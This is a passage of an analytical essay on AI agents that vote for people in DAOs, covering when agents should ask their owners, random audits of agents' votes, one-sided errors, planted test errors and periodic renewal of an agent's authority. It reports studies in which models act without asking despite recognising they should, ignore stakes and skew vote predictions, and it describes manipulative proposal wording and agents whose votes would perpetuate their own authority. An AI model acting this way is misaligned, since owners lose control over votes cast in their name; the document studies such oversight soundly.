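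Preferences may also be unclear or out of date. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) showed people conversations with an assistant that remembered what a user liked. When the user's preference had become uncertain, people wanted the assistant to ask, check or offer options in 82% of cases, and to act on the old preference in 8.5%. Eight language models responded in one of the approved ways 37% of the time on average, and the best did so 62% of the time. When the models could pick from a list, they chose a suitable response 82% of the time, so they could recognise when to ask but usually went ahead without asking.

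Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, found a similar gap with tasks such as deleting files and sending messages. All ten models tested stopped to ask the user less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate was 47.5% when judging and 4.2% when acting. The two settings differed in several ways, so the experiment can't identify the cause. For a voting agent, the safer design is to have the model estimate p and let ordinary software decide whether to ask by comparing the estimate with the threshold.

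That still leaves questions on which Ana's record implies no answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when stated preferences didn't settle a question, models relied on hidden assumptions, such as completing a partial ranking in alphabetical order. Giving models an explicit "uncertain" option stopped this in some settings but not others.

### Votes that never reach the owner

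Even a well-calibrated agent casts some wrong votes confidently, and the same people may be affected repeatedly. Ahnert and colleagues list the voters who were hardest to predict in a survey of the 2016 American election. They include a strong Democrat in California who voted for Trump and an extremely conservative, strong Republican in Texas who voted for Clinton. A calibrated statistical model gave their actual votes a probability of about zero. An agent that was right about 97% of its owners could be wrong about the same 3% on every related question and would never ask them. Lowering the threshold enough to catch these errors would also mean asking everyone else many more questions. Finding them requires a check that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

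The agent usually estimates V as well, and both estimates can be wrong for the same reason. If it wrongly infers that Ana supports advertising, it may also assume that she won't mind a yes vote. Models can also be insensitive to how much a decision matters. In Pochampally's tests, the model that agreed most often with human judges about when to ask didn't change its behaviour in any of 12 pairs of scenarios that differed in how serious a mistake would be. Some of those pairs differed in other ways too, but a model that didn't respond to the stakes in any of them is poorly suited to deciding which votes matter.

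A proposal's supporters also have a reason to make it look routine, since agents would then approve it without asking their owners. They might call a large transfer an "operational update" or bury a change to the voting rules in a long technical proposal. Gudiño-Rosero studied how strategically worded text can redirect the conclusions of AI-mediated deliberation, and tested ways to detect and resist it. Detection won't catch everything, and a misleading title may contain nothing that software would recognise as an attack.

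One remedy for both problems is a short list of categories that always need confirmation, whatever the agent thinks. Ana's list might include spending above €100,000, changes to the voting rules and elections of officers. The DAO should assign the category based on what the proposal does, such as how much money it moves, not on its title. Current models can follow such rules. When Pochampally gave three models explicit written policies, they decided correctly in 97.3% to 100% of cases, and all six errors were unnecessary questions.

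Ana will answer only so many questions, so asking about every vote in a protected category leaves fewer questions for other votes. If five of her 20 questions are about protected votes where the agent is 97% sure, she can expect to catch 0.15 wrong votes. If those five were about votes where the agent is 60% sure, she could expect to catch 2. Asking about the protected votes is better only if they matter at least 13 times as much, or if the agent is much less accurate on them than its stated confidence implies. Both are plausible for a change to the voting rules, but less so for every spending proposal over €500.

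### What silence should mean

The asking rule assumes that the agent casts its predicted vote if Ana doesn't reply. The agent could instead abstain or pass her vote to a delegate. Suppose a DAO has 100 members, all with agents. The agents are sure how 60 members would vote, and cast 32 votes for yes and 28 for no. They ask the other 40, and 20 reply, 6 with yes and 14 with no. For the 20 who don't reply, the agents predict 14 yes and 6 no.

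| If a member doesn't reply | Yes | No | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent votes anyway | 52 | 48 | 100 | Passes |
| The agent abstains | 38 | 42 | 80 | Fails |
| One delegate votes yes for all 20 | 58 | 42 | 100 | Passes |
| One delegate votes no for all 20 | 38 | 62 | 100 | Fails |

If the silent members think like those who replied, 6 of them want yes and 14 want no, and the proposal should fail by 56 votes to 44. The agents could be right about 12 of the 20, the 60% accuracy in Ana's example, and still reverse the result because their 8 errors all favour yes. Abstaining gives the right result here. But if the DAO required 85 members to vote, abstaining would make the poll invalid.

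If the errors were not one-sided, casting the votes would be better for the silent members. An agent with 60% accuracy adds a vote to its owner's side six times in ten and to the other side four times, so on average it helps her a little. Abstaining doesn't help her at all. It also changes when asking is worthwhile. A wrong vote moves the margin by two, because Ana's side loses a vote and the other side gains one, while an abstention moves it by one and so costs her about half as much. If silence means abstention, the agent should ask only if

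(1 − p)V − (1 − r)V/2 > c

If Ana answers half of the questions, asking about an 80% vote leaves her 0.05V worse off (0.20V − 0.25V) than if the agent simply voted, even before counting her time. Asking about a 60% vote still gains her 0.15V, compared with 0.20V if the agent votes when she doesn't answer.

Abstaining when people don't reply could also lower some groups' turnout more than others'. Suppose agents find conservatives harder to predict and ask them about 30% of votes, but ask liberals about only 10%. If half of these questions go unanswered, conservatives lose 15% of their votes and liberals lose 5%. If the agents cast those votes anyway, conservatives would get more wrong votes, so neither rule makes up for the agents' unequal accuracy.

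A delegate may understand the issue better than the agent, but the table shows how much power one delegate could gain from other people's silence. *Toward Web 4.0* cites experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and their groups did worse than when everyone voted. Those people chose to delegate, which someone who stays silent may not have done. If silence counts as delegation, Ana should name the delegate in advance, preferably a different one for each subject.

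Casting the predicted vote makes sense for minor questions, where a modest chance of being right is better than not voting. Abstaining makes more sense in the always-confirm categories, which exist because Ana doesn't trust the agent's predictions there. ExxonMobil's narrower voting instruction works this way for mergers.

### Asking before showing the prediction

The agent can ask "Should the DAO spend €40,000 on advertising?" or it can ask "I plan to vote yes to the advertising. Is that all right?" The second question is quicker to answer, but Ana has to notice that the agent's plan differs from her own view and then keep that view, the two steps at which automation bias is most harmful. The first question removes both steps because she chooses before she knows the agent's prediction. She still has to see the question and answer in time.

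Suppose owners who saw a wrong prediction rejected it 44% of the time, the upper estimate from Shaw and Nave's puzzles. If 80% of owners replied to the quicker question, which shows the prediction, they would correct about 35% of the wrong votes. Asking owners before showing the prediction would correct more if over 35% gave a considered answer. Puzzles aren't votes, so these figures are only illustrative, but asking first could get far fewer replies and still correct more errors.

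When Chan and colleagues checked their software's accuracy, participants gave their own answers before seeing the prediction. Event Horizon's vote preview showed the agent's choice first. A voting app could ask first, which would also provide answers for calibrating the agent that the prediction hasn't influenced. If the app then shows Ana a prediction that differs from her answer, it shouldn't invite her to reconsider, because that would give the agent a second chance to persuade her.

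The agent also has to ask a question that a short reply can settle. Pochampally answered models' questions with a fixed "yes, go ahead". The models then acted 97.5% of the time when they had asked only for permission, 75% when they had also asked for information, and 33% when they had asked about timing. Ana could cause the same confusion by replying yes to "Should I support the advertising, or wait for the revised budget?" Separate buttons for yes, no, abstain and "use your prediction" would avoid it. The last button would also let the provider distinguish owners who saw the question and chose to defer from those who didn't reply.

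### Early votes and late votes

If the DAO lets people change their votes, the agent can vote on the first day and replace that vote when Ana replies. Her vote then counts even if the agent later fails, and everyone can see the likely result while there is still time to respond. But the agent votes before it has read most of the discussion, and Ana may treat the recorded yes as a decision she has already made. Early votes can also influence other people, who may mistake a lead built from predictions for real support.

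Waiting until just before the poll closes gives Ana longer to answer and lets the agent learn from the debate, but it also hides the default votes from everyone else. In the 100-member DAO, the public count could be 38 to 42 until the last hour, when 20 predicted votes would change it to 52 to 48. Opponents who thought they were winning would have no time to ask the silent members what they wanted.

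A compromise is to publish agents' predictions early, in a total separate from the vote count, and to cast them as votes a day or two before the poll closes. People could then see how much of the support came from agents, and owners could still change their votes afterwards. If the agent's prediction changed after Ana had approved it, the agent would have to ask her again, and if she didn't reply, the choice she had approved should stand. This works only if the voting system allows votes to be changed. If votes are final, the agent has to ask first and wait as long as it safely can before voting.

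## Random audits of the agent's votes

An agent with a confirmation threshold doesn't ask its owner about votes it is confident in, including the ones it gets wrong. A random audit can find those errors because it selects default votes for the owner to check regardless of the agent's confidence. One owner can't answer enough questions to learn much about her own agent, but audits that combine many owners' answers can measure how often agents are wrong and which side their errors favour.

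### How an audit works

Suppose Ana agrees to answer about ten audit questions a year, and her agent casts 200 votes in that time. Each time the agent records a vote, an auditor runs a random draw with a 1 in 20 chance of selecting it. If the vote is selected, Ana sees the question and a neutral summary, but not the agent's choice or reasons. Software then compares her answer with the agent's vote. If the poll is still open, her answer replaces that vote.

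The draw has to come after the agent records its choice. Otherwise the provider could have the agent take extra care over the votes it knew Ana would check. The draw should also be public, so that nobody can rig it to avoid awkward votes. Texas uses publicly observable procedures to pick the ballots for its election audits, as Radcliffe reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (2026).

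Ana answers before seeing the agent's choice because people can misjudge how well an agent represents them. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in Britain to build agents that expressed their views on home energy. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. But when each person and their agent answered new questions separately, some pairs agreed on nearly everything and others on almost nothing.

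The audit also has to compare the agent's vote with Ana's own answer. *DAO-AI* (2025) scores an AI voter by how often it agrees with other voters, either weighting them by their tokens or counting each one equally. That is a reasonable test for an agent meant to represent a whole DAO, but a personal agent could score well by voting with the majority when its owner disagrees.

In the earlier example, Ana's agent was 97% confident in 140 of its 200 votes but got 14 of them wrong, and it didn't ask her about any of the 140. Random selection would take about seven of her ten audit questions from that group. In most years, she could expect to find at least one error there that the asking rule had missed.

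Audit questions use up attention that Ana could give to doubtful votes. If she answers 20 questions a year, all about the votes her agent is least sure of, she catches about 8 wrong votes, because the agent is wrong on 40% of them. Replacing five of those questions with random ones reduces the total to about 6.5. The auditor must also estimate the agent's error rate from the random votes alone, because including the doubtful ones would make the agent look much worse than it is.

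### How many checks it takes

If a share e of an agent's votes are wrong, the chance that n random checks find at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Share of votes that are wrong | Chance that ten checks find an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |

At ten checks a year, Ana would need almost six years to complete 59 checks, and her provider would probably have changed the agent's model several times by then. She also couldn't learn much from finding one error, since it could come from an agent that is wrong 5% of the time or one that is wrong 20% of the time.

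Pooling solves this by treating many owners' checks as one sample. The margin of error for the pooled error rate, at the usual 95% confidence, is about

1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n)

With 1,000 checks and 10% of votes wrong, the 95% margin of error is 1.9 percentage points. If each check takes 20 minutes and the DAO pays people €4 for it, the rate at which Ana values her time, the audit costs €4,000. Checking one vote from each of 1,000 owners is better than checking ten from each of 100, because an agent that misreads its owner once is likely to do so again, and more checks of the same agent add less information.

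Ana can't tell from a pooled error rate how good her own agent is. If the average is 10%, agents could be wrong 5% of the time for four fifths of owners and 30% of the time for the rest. The auditor can look for such gaps by comparing groups, but small groups need extra checks. A group that makes up 5% of owners would supply only 50 of the 1,000 checks, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points.

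### Errors that lean one way

Two sets of agents with the same error rate can have very different effects on a result. Suppose a DAO has 10,000 members, all with agents, of whom 4,800 would choose yes and 5,200 would choose no. Agents get 10% of votes wrong in both of the last two rows:

| Agents' errors | Wrong yes votes | Wrong no votes | Total yes | Total no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
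| None | 0 | 0 | 4,800 | 5,200 | Fails |
| Balanced | 520 | 480 | 4,840 | 5,160 | Fails |
| Mostly towards yes | 800 | 200 | 5,400 | 4,600 | Passes |

An audit should therefore report the lean, which is the share of votes wrongly cast for yes minus the share wrongly cast for no. In the last row the lean is 8% − 2% = 6 points. Each wrong vote moves the margin by two votes, so the margin moves by twice the lean, in this case from a 4-point defeat to an 8-point win. A lean towards the winning side is large enough to have changed the result if it exceeds half the reported margin.

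Real models do make errors that favor one side. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had two language models predict how thousands of Americans had voted in three presidential elections. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 85% of individual votes correctly and underestimated the overall Democratic share by only 3 points. But the overall figure was that close partly because errors offset each other, as the model underestimated the Democratic share by almost 11 points among men and overestimated it by 3.5 points among women. The overall error would be larger in a DAO whose members were mostly men.

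Asking the model five times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of people. Telling it not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community roughly doubled its largest error for any racial group in 2020. Leaving gender out of the profiles worked better, cutting the largest gender error by 42% with no significant loss of accuracy. A provider that audited only the overall error rate would have no reason to try this.

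It is hard to predict which way an agent's votes will lean. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested nine models on 48 Swiss referendums and found that two of them voted no 83–94% of the time, on progressive and conservative proposals alike. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), two older models voted for 43 of 47 proposals when they had no politician to imitate. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) found that a language model advising German voters recommended the far-right AfD much more often than a method based on experts' ratings of the parties did.

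In the Swiss and European tests, the models weren't predicting any particular person's vote. But an agent might fall back on the same habits if it knows little about its owner or is told to use its own judgement. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models vote for 100 invented Americans. When the models predicted each person's vote, 59% supported more immigration. When they judged what would be best for each person in the long term, support rose to 92%, closer to the models' own default position.

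An owner who sees only their own agent's votes can't tell whether agents tend to favour one side of an issue. In one of Fell's scenarios, an operator would slow down electric car charging when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour and the owner against. Each owner could have seen only one such disagreement. The sample of 12 people is too small to show how common these patterns are.

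### Estimating the true result

An audit of one proposal can also estimate what the result should have been. Suppose the auditor asks 1,000 of the DAO's 10,000 members about the proposal that passed with 54%, and finds that the agents' votes leaned 6 points towards yes. Subtracting the lean gives 48%, with a margin of error of about 2 points, so the proposal should probably have failed. Counting only the 1,000 answers would give a margin of error of about 3 points.

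The agents' predictions improve the estimate only if they are accurate enough. If they were wrong 30% of the time, with balanced errors, an estimate that corrected them using the sampled members' answers would be slightly less precise than one based on the answers alone. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* explains that a sample of human answers can correct the average error in a model's predictions but can't supply missing information about individuals. The DAO would learn that yes had about 600 votes too many, but not whose votes they were.

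An audit with 1,000 checks on a single proposal can test that proposal's result. The same number spread over 200 proposals would give five checks on each, which together would be enough to measure the agents' general accuracy over the year but not to test any one result. A DAO could run the general audit all year and save the single-proposal audit for close or important votes.

### What election audits have that agents lack

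Election officials use random samples similarly. All 50 American states and Washington, D.C. audit their elections, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*. In November 2026 Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit, a method 16 states already use.

Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain how a risk-limiting audit works. Auditors draw paper ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never find it, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full count when the reported result is wrong. With a 10% limit, a wrong result has at least a 90% chance of leading to a full count.

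In the simplest version, auditors look only at the votes on the sampled ballots. They can expect to examine 120 ballots if the winner really has 60% of the vote, and 3,860 if the winner has 52%. The size of the electorate hardly matters. About 97 ballots would have been enough to confirm Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, where 13.7 million people voted.

A comparison audit checks each sampled ballot against the machine's record of that ballot and usually needs fewer ballots. With a 10% risk limit and no errors in the sample, it needs 4.8/m ballots, where m is the winner's margin as a share of all ballots. Yes won by 8 points in the last row of the table, so 60 checks would be enough if none found an error. Each no voter found whose agent voted yes would add about 88 checks. About 8 in every 100 checks would find one, so the number of checks required would grow faster than the auditors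 could do them, and they would end up asking every voter. They should do so in this case because the reported result was wrong.

Agents with balanced errors could cause the same problem even when the result was right, because an error in the winner's favour adds more checks than an error in the loser's favour removes. Lindeman and Stark expect a working machine to give one candidate's vote to another very rarely. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time makes the equivalent error far more often, so a DAO would do better to estimate how far its agents' errors favour one side than to copy the comparison audit.

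The bigger difference is that a risk-limiting audit assumes that voters had a chance to check a paper record of their choices, and that each record has a correct interpretation. Lindeman and Stark warn that the audit may be "mere theater" if officials can't show that the ballots are complete and unaltered. Ana never marked a ballot on the advertising, so the only evidence of what she wanted is the answer she gives when the auditor asks.

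Both kinds of audit need a complete list to draw from. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) points out that if officials' list of ballots is missing some, an audit that samples from the list cannot find errors on the missing ballots. The list of default votes should therefore come from the DAO's own voting records, since a provider could leave out votes that would embarrass it.

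### Careless, changed and missing answers

An audit answer can show whether a vote was wrong only if the owner considers the question carefully. If an owner taps "no" after five seconds to clear the notification, the audit may count a right vote as wrong. Paying owners for their time may help. It may also help to have someone other than the agent's provider summarize the question, since the provider's software could slant the summary the same way as the vote.

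People also give different answers on different days. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of differing from the person's settled view. Two answers from the same person would then match 82% of the time, about the rate at which people repeated their survey answers in the digital twin research. An agent that matched 90% of its owners' settled views would also match 82% of their audit answers, so the measured error rate would be 18% when the true rate was 10%.

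Slips have much less effect on the lean, because they go in both directions. In the 10,000-member DAO, they would reduce the measured lean from 6 points to 5.6. An audit can therefore give a fairly good warning of one-sided errors even when the error rate it measures is much too high.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a common adjustment, which divides a model's accuracy by the share of answers that people repeat two weeks later. An auditor could measure this share by asking some owners the same question twice. But the agent in the example would get a perfect score, 82% divided by 82%, even though 10% of its votes were wrong. The adjustment shows how much of the disagreement could come from the owners' inconsistency, and the auditor should report the adjusted score alongside the error rate, not in place of it.

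Missing answers are a more serious problem. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 votes and gets 600 answers, of which 60 differ from the agents' choices. The error rate among those who answered is 10%, but the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6%, if the agents were right about everyone who didn't answer, to 46%, if they were wrong about all of them.

Election auditors can assume the worst about missing ballots because there are few of them. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, propose treating a sampled ballot that nobody can find as if it showed whatever would cast most doubt on the result. They prove that this keeps the audit within its risk limit even when the list of ballots is inaccurate. If two in five owners don't answer when asked about their agent's votes, applying the same rule to the missing answers would make almost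 any agent fail the audit.

People who don't answer may also differ from those who do. They have probably told their agents less, which would make the agents less accurate for them, and opponents of a proposal may be more eager to reply than people who mildly support it. One remedy is to choose at random some of the 400 who didn't answer and try much harder to reach them, by phoning them and offering more money. If agents were wrong about 20% of this group, the overall estimate would rise from 10% to 14%. The estimate would still leave out anyone who refused again.

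### Planting errors on purpose

An audit checks the agent's votes, but a provider could also test whether owners catch the agent's errors by planting some, as airports do with X-ray screeners. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. This makes threats appear more often, which should counter the tendency to miss rare items, and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get.

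In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners at a European airport caught 88% of the false threats. Screeners at many airports must retrain if their score falls below a minimum. The study didn't compare them with screeners who saw no false threats, so it can't show that the practice improves detection. Its main finding was that screeners rated 34% of the images as flawed or unrealistic, because a threat appeared to float, for example, or a gun lay on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. Screeners who learn to recognise the fakes may become better at passing the test than at finding real weapons.

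A planted vote would be a notice saying that Ana's agent had voted yes when it had actually voted no. The share of planted votes that owners caught would directly estimate the correction rate, which an operator can't learn from the override rate. One owner's results wouldn't be reliable. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly recommends combining a large amount of data before judging a screener. But five tests a year for each of 1,000 owners would give a good average.

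The average would probably be too high. The provider can plant an error only where it knows what Ana wants, for example by reversing an answer she gave in an audit. Most real errors are on questions where she hasn't stated a clear view, and these errors are harder to spot.

Planting errors also means lying to voters about their own votes. Screeners accept such deception as part of their job, but Ana isn't doing a job, so she should agree to it beforehand. The false vote should appear only on her screen, never in the actual poll. The provider should tell her the truth straight afterwards, whether or not she noticed the error. Even then, the error may influence her views, since people in the choice blindness experiments moved towards false answers they had accepted as their own. Planted errors should therefore be rare and concern minor questions.

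A dishonest provider could also claim that a real error was a test. To prevent this, providers could give an independent auditor a sealed list of the planted votes before sending any of them.

### Acting on the result

The provider could run the audit most easily, because it already has the votes and a way to reach the owners, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. Event Horizon could read every chat between its users and their agents but published no override rate. An auditor chosen by the DAO would be more credible, provided it controlled the random sampling, the wording of the questions and the publication of the results.

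But an outside auditor would learn how people wanted to vote. Lindeman and Stark note that checking individual ballots raises privacy concerns even in ordinary elections. In a secret ballot, Ana's device could compare the agent's vote with how she wanted to vote and report only whether the agent was right, wrongly voted yes or wrongly voted no. The auditor would need to combine these reports before anyone could link them to people, and avoid publishing totals for very small groups.

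The DAO should decide in advance what result would suspend an agent. Judging each owner's agent separately would be unfair. If two or more errors in ten checks led to suspension, 26% of agents with a true error rate of 10% would fail in a given year, while 38% of agents with a rate of 20% would pass. A limit on the pooled error rate is much more reliable, but it must allow for owners' slips. With the slips in the earlier example and a limit of 15%, the DAO would suspend agents that were wrong only 10% of the time.

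The limit for the lean should be stricter than the limit for the error rate. Agents that make many balanced errors still help their owners more on average than abstaining would, but a lean of 3 points can reverse any result with a reported margin below 6 points. Suspension could cover only the affected topic or group, and the agents could ask their owners about those votes until the provider fixes the problem and passes a new audit.

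Reopening a closed vote is harder. A risk-limiting audit can't harm a correct result, because it changes the outcome only after a full count of ballots that already exist. A DAO that discovered a large lean would have no ballots like these to count, so it would have to hold a new vote. Some people would have changed their minds and others wouldn't take part, so even a correct result might be overturned. The losing side would also have a reason to demand an audit after every vote.

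By then the DAO may have spent the money too. It could avoid this by waiting a week before carrying out any close decision and auditing the vote during that week. If the lean exceeded half the margin, the DAO would ask every member whose agent had voted by default to choose for themselves. It would then count only their replies and the votes that people had cast in person. Routine decisions with large margins could go ahead at once.

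## Periodic renewal of the agent's authority

An agent that passes its audits can still vote for years on behalf of someone who has forgotten about it. Under periodic renewal, its authority lapses unless the owner confirms it at set intervals. The Internet Computer, a blockchain whose token holders can set their votes to copy those of other voters, adopted such a rule in 2025. More than a fifth of its voting power lapsed within a month of the first deadline, even though holders lost income as a result.

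### How the Internet Computer's rule works

People who lock up ICP, the Internet Computer network's token, for at least six months can vote on the network's software and rules, and they earn rewards for voting. They can vote directly or follow up to 15 other voters on each topic. According to Internet Computer's *Neurons*, a follower votes yes if more than half of those voters do, and no if at least half vote no.

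Many early holders never chose whom to follow, because the system set them by default to follow DFINITY, the foundation behind the network. On one technical proposal before the rule took effect, 99.6% of all voting power was cast. DFINITY owned 19.7% of the total, and holders with another 70.4% followed it.

In *Increasing Decentralization & Reducing ICP Inflation with a Single Proposal*, DFINITY gave two main reasons for periodic confirmation. Every holder would have to choose consciously at least once, and would then have a regular reason to reconsider. DFINITY conceded that confirmation alone would probably not spread power more widely, since holders also needed other active voters whom they could follow.

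Each holding has a timer, which restarts when the holder votes directly, chooses whom to follow or confirms an existing choice. If Ana last did one of these things on 1 September, she keeps her full voting power until 1 March. It then falls steadily and reaches zero around 1 April, when the system also deletes the list of voters she follows.

The network's app shows how long each holding has left, with a warning in the last month before the decline starts. One button confirms the choices for every holding in the table. Only people who open the app see the warning, and the app can't detect some holdings that people control through a separate hardware device.

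Any of the three actions restores a holder's power at once, but only for new proposals, because the network records everyone's voting power when a proposal is submitted. Someone who returns after seven months to oppose an open proposal casts a vote with no weight. The designers saw some benefit in this, because it stops a long-absent holder from suddenly swinging a result. It would be a poor rule for voting agents, because if Ana comes back after just hearing about a vote that matters to her, she is using the override as intended.

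### How much voting power lapsed

The available counts come from a critic of the rule, who posts as Accumulating.icp and took them from the network's public dashboard. The forum thread *Periodic confirmation of following is released!* records 45 million lapsed votes at first and 66 million eight days later. In *Redesign Periodic Followee Confirmation*, the critic put the loss at 107.7 million by late March 2025, or 22% of the original total of about 497 million, leaving 389.5 million.

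Holders who had done nothing began losing voting power on 2 March, so by 27 March they had lost a little over four fifths of it, with several days of decline left. If nobody else came back, the final loss would have been about 130 million, or 26%. The critic had estimated 132 million by doubling the mid-month figure.

A higher figure of 175 million also appears in the dispute, but it began as a projection. The critic assumed that participation would settle at 65%, which would leave about 325 million votes. A later post in *Redesign Periodic Followee Confirmation* described the 175 million as already visible, which the counts don't support.

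Before the launch, an analysis cited by the rule's designers assumed that 80% of voting power would stay active, while the critic expected 40%, according to the design discussion *Periodic confirmation*. The outcome was much closer to 80%. But these are shares of voting power, not people, so a few large holders could account for much of what lapsed or much of what remained. Some of the lapsed votes must also have belonged to people who had died or lost their keys.

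In an earlier reset, the network stopped applying its general default to governance proposals, so holders had to choose whom to follow on that topic or vote themselves. Participation was about 40% shortly afterwards and later recovered to about 60%. Governance proposals counted 20 times as much as others towards rewards at the time, so holders who did nothing lost a good deal of income. The recovery suggests that some people who miss a deadline want to take part but need longer to find out that something has changed.

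A personal voting agent would probably not pay its owner to renew it. But someone who chose an agent last year may be easier to reach than the many people the Internet Computer's default had enrolled without their asking to follow anyone.

### Fewer votes and larger shares

Supporters of the rule argue that votes nobody supervises shouldn't decide anything. Participants in *Periodic confirmation* pointed out that without the rule, people who had died or lost their keys would keep voting through whomever they followed. Opponents reply that removing these votes gives everyone else, including the largest holder, more power.

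If a share L of all votes lapses, a holder who stays active sees their share of the total rise from s to

s / (1 − L)

DFINITY held 20.03% of voting power before the first deadline. With 22% of votes gone, the formula puts its share at about 25.6%, and the critic measured 25.53% in late March. The number of votes needed for a majority of all voting power also fell, from about 249 million to 195 million.

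The designers answered that the lapsed tokens were still locked, so an attacker couldn't buy them. With 80% of votes active, an outsider would need 40% of the original total, which would mean buying nearly all the ICP on the market. This argument works for outsiders, but the critic was more worried about DFINITY, which already had a fifth of the votes.

DFINITY's influence also depends on its followers, some of whom the rule removed. Its share of the votes cast, including followers' votes, falls only if the lapsing votes followed it at a higher rate than votes in general. By the critic's own figures, that share fell from 94.8% to 87.8% on one technical topic and from 86% to 81.7% on another, but rose from 94.5% to 97.1% on a third. Most of the drop on the first topic came from a block of 30 million votes that had stopped following DFINITY. On governance motions, where the earlier reset had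 already removed the default followers, its share rose from 34.1% to 42%.

The critic wanted the network to delete inactive holders' lists of whom to follow but keep counting their voting power in the total. DFINITY objected that urgent security fixes would then be hard to pass, since a proposal takes effect immediately only with a majority of all voting power. Otherwise it must wait until the voting period ends, when a majority of the voting power cast can be enough, even if only 3% of the total was cast. A DAO that never needs instant decisions could follow the critic's advice. Ana's agent would then lose its authority, but she would still count as a member and could vote in any open poll.

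### What happens when subscriptions need renewing

In *Selling Subscriptions* (2023), Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney used payment card records to study ten subscription services. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the seller often can't collect the next payment until the customer enters the new number, so customers who had stopped thinking about the payment have to decide whether to continue it. Many more people dropped their subscriptions at that point than in ordinary months. The economists estimated that customers' inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service.

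Some of those who left may have wanted the service but put off typing in the number, so a lapse doesn't prove that a subscription was unwanted. Likewise, an owner who fails to renew an agent may still want it. But the wide variation between services suggests that inattention matters much more for some products than others, and it seems likely to matter a great deal for an agent that costs nothing and works in the background.

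People partly foresee their own inattention. In an experiment for *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (2023), Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain randomly offered readers of a European newspaper a trial subscription that either renewed or cancelled automatically. Between 24% and 36% fewer readers took up the offer when it renewed automatically. Those who did were more likely to be paying just after the trial ended, as one would expect from inertia.

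A voting agent whose authority expires might therefore attract cautious people who would refuse a permanent one. That would be an advantage of renewal even if few owners used the deadline to reconsider. It wouldn't apply if a state assigned the agents, because people wouldn't be deciding whether to sign up.

### What a renewal should ask

Pressing the Internet Computer's button takes seconds and shows little more than that somebody with access to the account is still there. It doesn't show that the holder has looked at how their chosen voters behaved. Rewards can even push people towards an unconsidered choice. In *Refresher on NNS voting rewards*, one user whose rewards had stopped reported following only DFINITY after that, because the payments then arrived normally.

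When an AI agent can vote, voting activity may not show that a person is still involved. On the Internet Computer, a holder can give another key permission to vote and to confirm whom the holding follows. If Ana gave such a key to an AI agent that voted directly, each vote would restart the renewal timer, and the authority she gave it would never lapse, however long she ignored it. A renewal rule for agents therefore has to require an action that only the owner can take.

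In a more demanding renewal, Ana could say how she would have voted on five recent questions before seeing how her agent voted, as in the blind comparison in an audit. Five answers are too few to measure the agent's accuracy, but they could expose a gross misreading of her views. Alternatively, the agent could discard its notes and interview her again. This would catch changed opinions and errors in the notes, but it would take perhaps half an hour, and many owners would never finish.

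Suppose 1,000 people have agents. For 800 of them the agent is right 95% of the time, and for the other 200 it is right only 70% of the time. Suppose also that 80% of owners complete a one-click renewal and 60% complete a review. Half of the owners with poor agents who do the review find and fix the problem, which raises their agents' accuracy to 95%.

| Design | Agents still voting | Poor agents still voting | Right votes minus wrong votes, per proposal |
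|---|---|---|---|
| No renewal | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| One click, or the authority lapses | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| Review, or the authority lapses | 600 | 60 | 510 |
| Review, with only a reminder for those who skip it | 1,000 | 140 | 830 |

The strict review removes more poor agents than any other design but does worst on the last measure, because it also leaves 320 people unrepresented whose agents were serving them well. About 75% of owners would have to complete the strict review for it to match the one-click design. A review without a penalty does best, because even an agent that is right 70% of the time helps its owner more often than it hurts.

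This counts against lapsing only if errors are balanced between yes and no. If all the poor agents' errors favoured yes, they would move the margin by 120 votes with no renewal and by 36 under the strict review. The last column also counts a correct vote in full even if its owner has never thought about it. Someone who believes the right to override exists to keep the vote the person's own would not count that vote in full, and would have more reason to let the authority lapse. Reminders cannot reach an owner who has died, so any scheme needs a date after which silence ends the agent's authority.

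A reasonable design would combine an optional yearly review with a one-click confirmation required every second year. If the owner misses a confirmation, the agent could first lose authority over the categories that always need the owner's approval, and only later over routine votes.

### Fixed dates and triggers

A fixed renewal date is easy to understand but unrelated to when an agent goes wrong. If Ana's agent casts 200 votes a year and starts misjudging her preferences at a random moment, a six-monthly renewal comes about 50 votes later on average. Monthly renewals would cut that to about 8 votes, but she would get 12 requests a year and would probably start approving them without checking.

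A renewal could instead follow an event, such as the provider replacing the model behind the agent. Asking Ana to renew after every update would be excessive, because providers update their software often and most updates would not affect her. The provider could first run the new model on her last 200 questions. If it would have voted differently on 12, the agent could ask her about several of those, which would use her time better than a general request to confirm. A proposal to widen the agent's powers, for example from grants to elections of officers, should also require a new confirmation.

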